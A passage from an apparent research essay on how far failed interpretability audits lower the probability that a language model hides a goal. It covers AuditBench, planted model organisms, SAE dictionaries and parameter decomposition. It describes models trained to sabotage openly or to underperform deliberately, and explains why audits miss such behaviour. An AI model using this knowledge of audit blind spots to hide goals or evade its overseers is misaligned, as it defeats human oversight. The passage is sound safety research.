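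DeLeeuw and colleagues made a related comparison using 149 prompts about insider trading. Latent activity separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", so they may reflect the subject matter of the answers more than dishonesty.

A missing latent, a wrong label and a wrong search term all lower d, and a count of planted goals would include their effect. A missing latent requires another dictionary, while the other two faults only require re-examining the same one.

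### Eighteen goals found in twenty models

Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 planted goals. The best estimate of d, the probability that auditors find a planted goal, is 0.9, with a 95 per cent binomial interval from about 0.68 to 0.99. If d were at the lower end, auditors would find 18 or more goals in only about 2.5 per cent of such tests.

If the prior probability of a hidden goal is 0.1, a failed search lowers it to about 1.1 per cent. The result is 3.4 per cent if d is at the lower end of its interval, and about 0.1 per cent if it is at the upper end. Stronger claims would require much larger tests. In the first section, lowering a prior of 0.3 to below 0.01 required a d of about 0.98. To raise the lower end of the interval to that value, auditors would have to test 183 planted goals and find them all.

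This interval assumes 20 independent goals. AuditBench has 896 runs for each tool, but they cover only 14 behaviours. If all the runs were independent, the interval for the best tool would be 0.55 to 0.61. If the tool instead found each behaviour either always or never, the evidence would amount to about 8 successes in 14, and the interval would be 0.29 to 0.82. The correct width is somewhere between these two, and more runs on the same models would not remove the uncertainty about new behaviours.

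**False alarms.** The formula also assumes that a search never finds a goal in a model without one. AuditBench's agent must name ten behaviours in every run, so it would name ten for an innocent model too. Its success rate is therefore not quite the d of an auditor who is free to report that there is nothing to find. If f is the probability of a false alarm, the probability after a failed search is

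p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With p = 0.1, d = 0.9 and f = 0.5, this gives 2.2 per cent instead of 1.1, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring when the auditor often raises false ones.

To estimate f, a test has to include models with nothing planted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two such models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. A human auditor, using transcripts from an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. This audit produced a detection rate without a feature dictionary, but because it tested only three saboteurs, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 0.29 to 1. If the rate were 0.29, a failed search would reduce a prior of 0.1 only to 0.073.

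Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the sabotage, but averaging its scores over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to a model's behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

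### Planted goals as a sample of real ones

A detection rate for planted goals applies to a real hidden goal only if the planted goals are a fair sample of the goals that models might have. They may not be, because researchers usually plant a goal by briefly training a finished model on text almost entirely about that goal.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models of this kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and the model it was finetuned from on 10,000 unrelated passages and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and added it to the finetuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". An agent with these results identified the general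 purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

The difference seems to come from training on examples that all share a theme, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed it. A goal that developed gradually over varied training data might leave no comparable trace. The auditor may also lack an original model without the goal for comparison. On this evidence, tests with planted goals would overestimate d.

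Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then trained other models to imitate the first models' answers.

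Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the imitators. The rate was only 5.6 per cent for imitators of a model that had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A failed search would reduce a 10 per cent prior probability of a quirk to 6.1 per cent for the directly trained models, but only to 9.5 per cent for this last group, even though the models behave much alike. SAEs produced so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

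The results did not confirm that mixing in ordinary text makes quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. A method that looks more natural therefore does not always produce a harder target, which makes it hard to say which models with planted quirks are realistic.

Planting a goal can also make it harder to find than a real one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting often damages the model. In a set of 80 models with hidden decision rules, the released versions scored about 86 per cent as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked about a decision.

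Wang and colleagues also analysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models using the logit lens, a method that converts activations in a middle layer directly into predicted tokens. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). If this holds more widely, the logit lens could work better on an undamaged model with a real goal than on many models with planted goals. But this is a correlation across a small set of models, and other tools may behave differently.

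Some evidence suggests that auditing methods also work on behaviours nobody planted. The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours also found unexpected ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This makes it less likely that the agent detects only the side effects of planting. But nobody knows how many unplanted behaviours it missed, so its detection rate for them is unknown.

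### The choice of reference class

Applying a success rate to a hidden goal requires choosing a group of cases that includes it. The goal belongs to many such groups, and the rate can differ between them, which is known as the reference-class problem. The table shows the effect of this choice for AuditBench's best tool, using the tool's success rate as d and a prior of 0.1. The rate for demonstrations follows from the other two rates because each group contains half the models.

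| Planted models used to estimate d | d | Probability of a hidden goal after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| All 56 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 0.31 | 7.1% |

Every row uses the same auditor, tool and 14 behaviours. Success rates vary by a similar amount when the runs are grouped by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but the tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. If the probability of a hidden goal is 10 per cent before the search, a failed search could reduce it to 0.7 per cent if a real goal would resemble the first behaviour, but only to 7.5 per cent if it would resemble the second.

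The overall d depends on the mix of models in the benchmark, just as the coverage fraction depended on the list of latents. If Sheshadri and colleagues added another 28 models trained on documents, with the same success rate as the existing ones, the overall d would rise from 0.58 to 0.67 without any improvement in the tool. Splitting a latent that the auditor had already read raised coverage in the same way.

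The choice of reference class is less arbitrary than the other choice, because it depends on a claim about how hidden goals arise, and evidence about training can count for or against that claim. Researchers can also report d separately for each class, so readers who disagree about the right mix can calculate their own figure.

An auditor who is unsure can give each class c a weight w_c, the probability that a real goal would belong to it, and use

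d = Σ w_c d_c.

The weights assigned to the classes of goals serve the same purpose as the prior map in a search at sea. One class should cover goals unlike any that researchers have planted, and no test has measured d for that class. Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally that good test results cannot put an upper limit on the chance that a model has a hidden objective, because a model with one can produce the same results as a model without one.

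Suppose the auditor gives this unmeasured class a weight of 0.5 and assumes, as the worst case, that the search would find none of its members. If d is 0.9 for the rest, the overall d is 0.45, and a failed search reduces a prior of 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. Even if the search had found every planted goal, the result would fall only to 5.3 per cent.

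## Whether any coverage fraction can be independent of the dictionary

An auditor who counts latents in effect treats a hidden goal as equally likely to be at any of them. But an even spread over one description of the possibilities is usually uneven over another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory known only to make cubes with sides up to one metre long. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. If all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8, because these are also the cubes with a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre.

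Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* shows that lists of yes-or-no properties have the same problem. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread probability distribution that fits the known facts. If we know nothing about an object, the principle gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful. If we instead list red, blue and green as separate properties and define "colourful" as having at least one of them, the probability becomes 7/8, because seven of the eight possible combinations include a colour.

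Known facts do not always remove the difference between lists. Suppose we know that half of all birds fly. If the list contains "bird" and "flies", the principle gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If the list contains "bird" and "flying bird", the probability is 2/3, because every flying bird is a bird and only three combinations are possible.

Halpern and Koller prove that when the known facts contain no probabilities, a rule that gives the same answers under every description can do little more than logical deduction. It cannot even assume by default that two unrelated properties are independent. If an auditor has read half the latents and knows only that a goal has a latent somewhere in the dictionary, deduction shows only that the probability of having read the right one is between 0 and 1. So a rule that computes coverage from the dictionary alone either gives answers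 that change with the choice of dictionary or gives no useful figure.

As a compromise, they suggest requiring the same answer only under a limited class of redescriptions. For example, a rule might have to give the same answer when "colourful" is replaced with "red, blue or green", but not when "red" is replaced with "sparrow". To use this, an auditor would need to know which changes of dictionary only redescribe the network and which change what is being described.

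### Why a distorted chart does no harm

It would be easy to conclude that any change of coordinates spoils a search, but that is wrong. If we learn that the factory's machines make all side lengths equally likely, the probability of a side of at most half a metre is 1/2 in any coordinates. Volumes are then not equally likely. The density at volume v is 1/(3v^(2/3)), and adding it up from 0 to 1/8 gives (1/8)^(1/3), which is again 1/2. In general, when a coordinate x becomes y, the density changes according to

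p_new(y) = p_old(x) × |dx/dy|,

and the last factor compensates exactly for the stretching.

A Mercator chart enlarges areas at 60 degrees north about four times as much as areas at the equator. If a wreck is equally likely to be in either of two equal-sized patches of sea, one at each latitude, the northern patch holds 50 per cent of the probability even though it fills 80 per cent of their combined area on the chart. The choice of projection doesn't affect a ship's chance of detecting the wreck either, and it would not have changed the weights of the 75,000 points that the analysts drew for Flight 447.

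Halpern and Koller distinguish between updating a prior on evidence and having to produce probabilities from a few facts. Most of their results concern the second task.

An auditor with a prior would be as safe as the navigator. Let π_i be the probability that a hidden goal, if there is one, is at place i, and let d_i be the chance of detecting it there. Then

d = Σ π_i d_i.

If a latent splits in two, its π is divided between the halves, and d stays the same as long as the auditor would recognise the goal equally well at either half. So something other than the coordinates prevents an auditor from calculating coverage.

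The first obstacle is that the places to search, the latents, don't always correspond from one dictionary to another. A wreck in one cell of a coarse chart lies in exactly one cell of a finer chart, while in the coloured-shapes example, a goal that concerns everything blue is at one latent of the small dictionary and spread over three latents of the large one. When two dictionaries are trained with different seeds, many latents in one have no counterpart in the other, so there is no rule for transferring their probabilities. The goal may also be at none of the listed latents, in which case the π_i add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

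Auditors also lack a prior. The Flight 447 analysts had nine earlier accidents and the positions of recovered bodies, but there is no comparable record of where real hidden goals turned up. Auditors also don't know d_i for most latents. Unlike a sonar operator, who can test the instrument by towing it over a known object, they would need to know whether the latent's description is accurate and whether they would recognise its significance.

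### Atomic features

If a network had one correct list of features, auditors would at least agree on the places. Peng and colleagues, whose dictionaries for two embedding models kept many latents as they grew, make the best case so far that such a list exists. They postulate that the model builds its representation of every text x from M fixed directions, which they call atoms:

f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + … + z_M(x)a_M.

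For any text, at most K coefficients are non-zero, and none is negative. The directions must also satisfy a form of the restricted isometry property, so that no two sets of K directions can produce the same vector.

Suppose also that every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, with sufficiently varied strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary of this kind can then describe every representation exactly with the same M and K, or with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once. M and K would therefore be properties of the network, and M could serve as the denominator of a coverage fraction.

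The coloured shapes show how much the result depends on the assumptions. If every colour and shape always appears at full strength, the nine-latent dictionary meets the theorem's conditions with K = 1. The six-latent dictionary is smaller but uses two latents at once, which is exactly the doubling the theorem allows. So the atoms would be "blue square", "blue circle" and so on, although most people would say the parts are colours and shapes. The six latents do not qualify as atoms because the theorem requires every pair to occur, and no input is both blue and red.

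No one can train a dictionary of M entries without knowing M, so Peng and colleagues also ask what smaller dictionaries learn. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. Their recovery principle guarantees that a well-trained dictionary with m entries contains atom i if

p_i ≥ C × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M),

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The dictionary must use the right K, and no atom may nearly always appear with another. Larger dictionaries should therefore contain a longer stretch of the same ranking.

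One test compared SAE dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, trained on five different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, at most 15 per cent had a match, and the median was 1 per cent. The dictionaries would probably have shared far fewer latents if each one's directions had depended only on its training text.

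Another test covered broad and narrow features, using lists of letter prefixes, cities and biological species. Dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were the best on average at recovering every level of the hierarchy. The researchers traced a line from food to potatoes to hash browns in the largest dictionary. They describe the latents of smaller dictionaries as molecules, or mixtures of atoms that often occur together. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which has its own latent in the largest dictionary.

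They also compared the two embedding models with each other. In each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more with that of a latent from the other model. That is only 8 per cent, but Google trained one model and Nvidia the other, and a random pair of latents would almost never correlate so strongly.

These results are better evidence for a common core of features than for a complete list. The theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different text share many latents, but it does not predict how many because C is unspecified. An overlap of 26 per cent would fit the theory as well as 59 per cent does. The researchers call their guarantee weak. If the frequency of atoms falls in proportion to i^(−1.5), a dictionary must be eight times as large to double the number of atoms it is guaranteed to contain, though their simulations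 recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number.

The tests also used only embedding models, and activations inside a language model may behave differently. If a sparse sum described them exactly, the error should approach zero as the dictionary grows. Instead, it seems to level off, as it did at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Those SAEs may have had too few active latents, but even with 200 active latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts that the error will stay above 17 per cent of the variance however large the dictionary becomes. Either these activations contain something besides a sparse sum, or SAEs trained in the usual way fail to find the right one.

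Even if the theory is correct, an auditor cannot yet calculate the fraction, because nobody knows M, the total number of genuine atoms. An auditor who has read 100,000 of them has covered 10 per cent if M is a million, but only 1 per cent if M is ten million. The fraction would also count every atom equally. A hidden goal might be a rare atom or a combination of common ones, such as "code review" and "inserting an error", in which case an auditor could read both descriptions and suspect nothing.

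### What each SAE design assumes

The uniqueness theorem applies only to dictionaries that represent each activation as a sum of a few directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025) argue that every SAE design is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged and tends to miss concepts arranged differently. On this view, a dictionary is one useful decomposition among several, and no single one supplies the total needed for a coverage fraction.

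The argument starts from the region of activation space where a latent is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a network stores three concepts along the same direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, one boundary can separate the strongest or the weakest from the others, but it can't isolate the middle one. TopK latents compete with one another, so their regions are more flexible, but they mostly separate concepts by angle. The fixed k also suits only concepts that need about the same number of dimensions.

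Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of at most about 0.5. Their own SpaDE design, in which latents respond to the distance from a learned point, scored 1. In another test, with five clusters that filled between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

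SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are separate in distance, and the researchers do not present it as the best design. They also tested only concepts that exclude each other, whereas a language model represents many concepts at once. But their results do weaken the evidence for atoms in one way, because Peng and colleagues trained only TopK SAEs, and the agreement among their dictionaries could come partly from that shared design.

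The number of dictionary entries a concept takes up also depends on how the concept is defined. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish dictionaries of directions from dictionaries of points. In a dictionary of directions, a group of latents captures a curve if their sums can reach all of it. In a dictionary of points, the latents lie along the curve, close enough together to reproduce its shape. The circle for the time of year might therefore take up four entries in one dictionary and twelve in another, even if both represent it well.

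### Description length

Instead of looking for the true features, one could look for the shortest description of the activations and use its length in bits as the total. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs in this way. They imagine sending the activations to a friend in two parts, the coefficients for each token and the decoder, which contains the dictionary. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so over a large body of text the coefficients account for nearly all the bits. For each token, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents, L0 of them active, and B bits for each coefficient, this takes at most about

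L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A third option is a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text, only one of which is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. The published figure equals 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. It also reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing beyond rounding.

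This approach gives a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, which the sparsity penalty does not. Suppose two features are each present on 10 per cent of tokens, and a third latent could be added for the case where both are present. If the features are independent, specifying which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per token without the extra latent and 0.95 with it, so adding it makes the description slightly longer. If they occur together on 8 per cent of tokens, the extra latent shortens the description to 0.69 bits. Among SAEs with the same error on images of handwritten digits, one of intermediate size gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes, whereas those of larger dictionaries represented nearly whole digits and those of smaller ones represented fragments.

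An auditor could then define coverage as the share of the bits that belongs to latents they have read. But someone has to choose how much error to allow, how precisely to send each coefficient, and which text to describe. In the digit experiment, the researchers allowed a squared error of 0.015 and used about 5 bits per coefficient. Allowing a different amount of error could lead to a different choice of dictionary and so change the total number of bits.

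Which dictionary the principle favours also depends on the code. If all coloured shapes appear at full strength, the sender needs no bits for the coefficients, and the formula gives 2 × log₂ 6, or 5.2 bits, for the six-latent dictionary and log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, for the nine-latent one. But if the sender uses the fact that every input has one colour and one shape, the six-latent dictionary needs only log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which is also 3.2 bits. The six-latent dictionary then takes fewer bits in total, because its decoder has six directions to send instead of nine.

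Rare features also still have almost no effect on the coverage figure. A latent that is active on one token in a million adds about 0.00003 bits per token to the 1,405, or 0.000002 per cent, so an auditor who left it unread would report essentially the same coverage.

### The network's parameters

A goal that training has put into a model must be somewhere in its parameters, the learned numbers that define the network. The parameters are therefore a search space that contains the goal, whereas any feature dictionary might omit it. They are also the same for everyone who has a copy of the network.

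A single parameter usually means nothing on its own, so the auditor has to interpret larger parts of the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's parameter vector into components that sum to the original. The method aims to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few of them as possible for each input. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

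The same matrix can be divided into a sum of parts in more than one way. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one part that keeps only a vector's component along (1, 0) and another that keeps only its component along (0, 1). It is also the sum of parts that do the same for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To choose between such divisions, researchers have to consider how the network uses its parameters on real inputs and decide what counts as simple.

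Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. About 10,000 of these were in use, and a typical token needed 205.

Their method discourages splitting during training. On each token, a second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs, and training requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random combinations, while the new one also searches for the combinations that damage the output most. Suppose training replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies and marked only one as needed on each token. Whenever the test left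 the other nine in place, the output would be far too large, so the split would raise the loss.

The defence appears to work. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The number of subcomponents in use depends less on the size the designer picks than any other total researchers have counted so far.

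The coverage fraction still depends on other choices. The counts of 10,000 and 6,500 to 7,000 use different thresholds for whether a subcomponent is in use. The lower count includes only subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, so it could exclude one that serves a rare goal. The designer also sets the weights of five loss terms and requires every subcomponent to be a column times a row. The researchers say they are not confident that their choices are optimal. They also left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and holds more than half of the parameters.

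The decomposition is also not yet fully faithful. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately, and a 160-step search made it break down completely. So the requirement that rules out splitting holds only approximately, and only for a small model.

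Even with a stable list of subcomponents, a coverage fraction requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Counting them equally assumes that each is equally likely to serve a hidden goal. Weighting them by the size of their parameters fails for the same reason as explained variance, since rescaling can change the sizes without changing the output. Parameter space contains the target but doesn't provide a prior over where it is.

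### Comparing searches without a fraction

If one auditor has examined everything another has, and more, the first has covered at least as much under any measure, so we can compare them without choosing one. A count can hide this, as it did when coverage fell for the auditor who moved to a larger GPT-2 dictionary and read some of its new latents, even though the second search contained the first.

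Detection probabilities obey a similar rule. Let d_i be the chance that one search finds a goal at place i, and e_i the chance that another search does. If d_i is at least as large as e_i at every place, then Σ π_i d_i is at least as large as Σ π_i e_i for every prior π, so we can rank the searches without knowing the prior. If e_i is larger at any place, a prior concentrated there makes the second search better.

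For most pairs of searches, therefore, which one is more likely to find the goal depends on the probabilities assigned to the latents. Suppose one auditor reads latents 1 and 2 of the toy dictionary, another reads latents 2 and 3, and both would recognise the goal in any latent they read. If the goal is at latents 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the first auditor finds it with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the first auditor finds it with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.9.

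Auditors who use separately trained dictionaries are usually in this position. Dictionaries trained with different seeds share only some of their latents, so an auditor who has read one has not read all of the other. A larger dictionary may not contain all of a smaller one either. Even in the experiments by Peng and colleagues, some latents had no match in a larger dictionary. An auditor who switches to a better dictionary and discards the earlier results may therefore know less about some part of the network than before.

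Auditors can nest their searches. Matryoshka SAEs contain their smaller dictionaries by design. With an ordinary SAE, the auditor can freeze the existing latents and train only new ones, or read a second dictionary and keep the findings from the first. Continuing to train the whole SAE on new text does not ensure nesting, because the old latents may change direction.

An order of this kind shows that today's search is at least as good as last month's, but not how good either is. If an auditor reads one more latent every day, the search never gets worse under any prior, but its detection probability may never reach 0.1.
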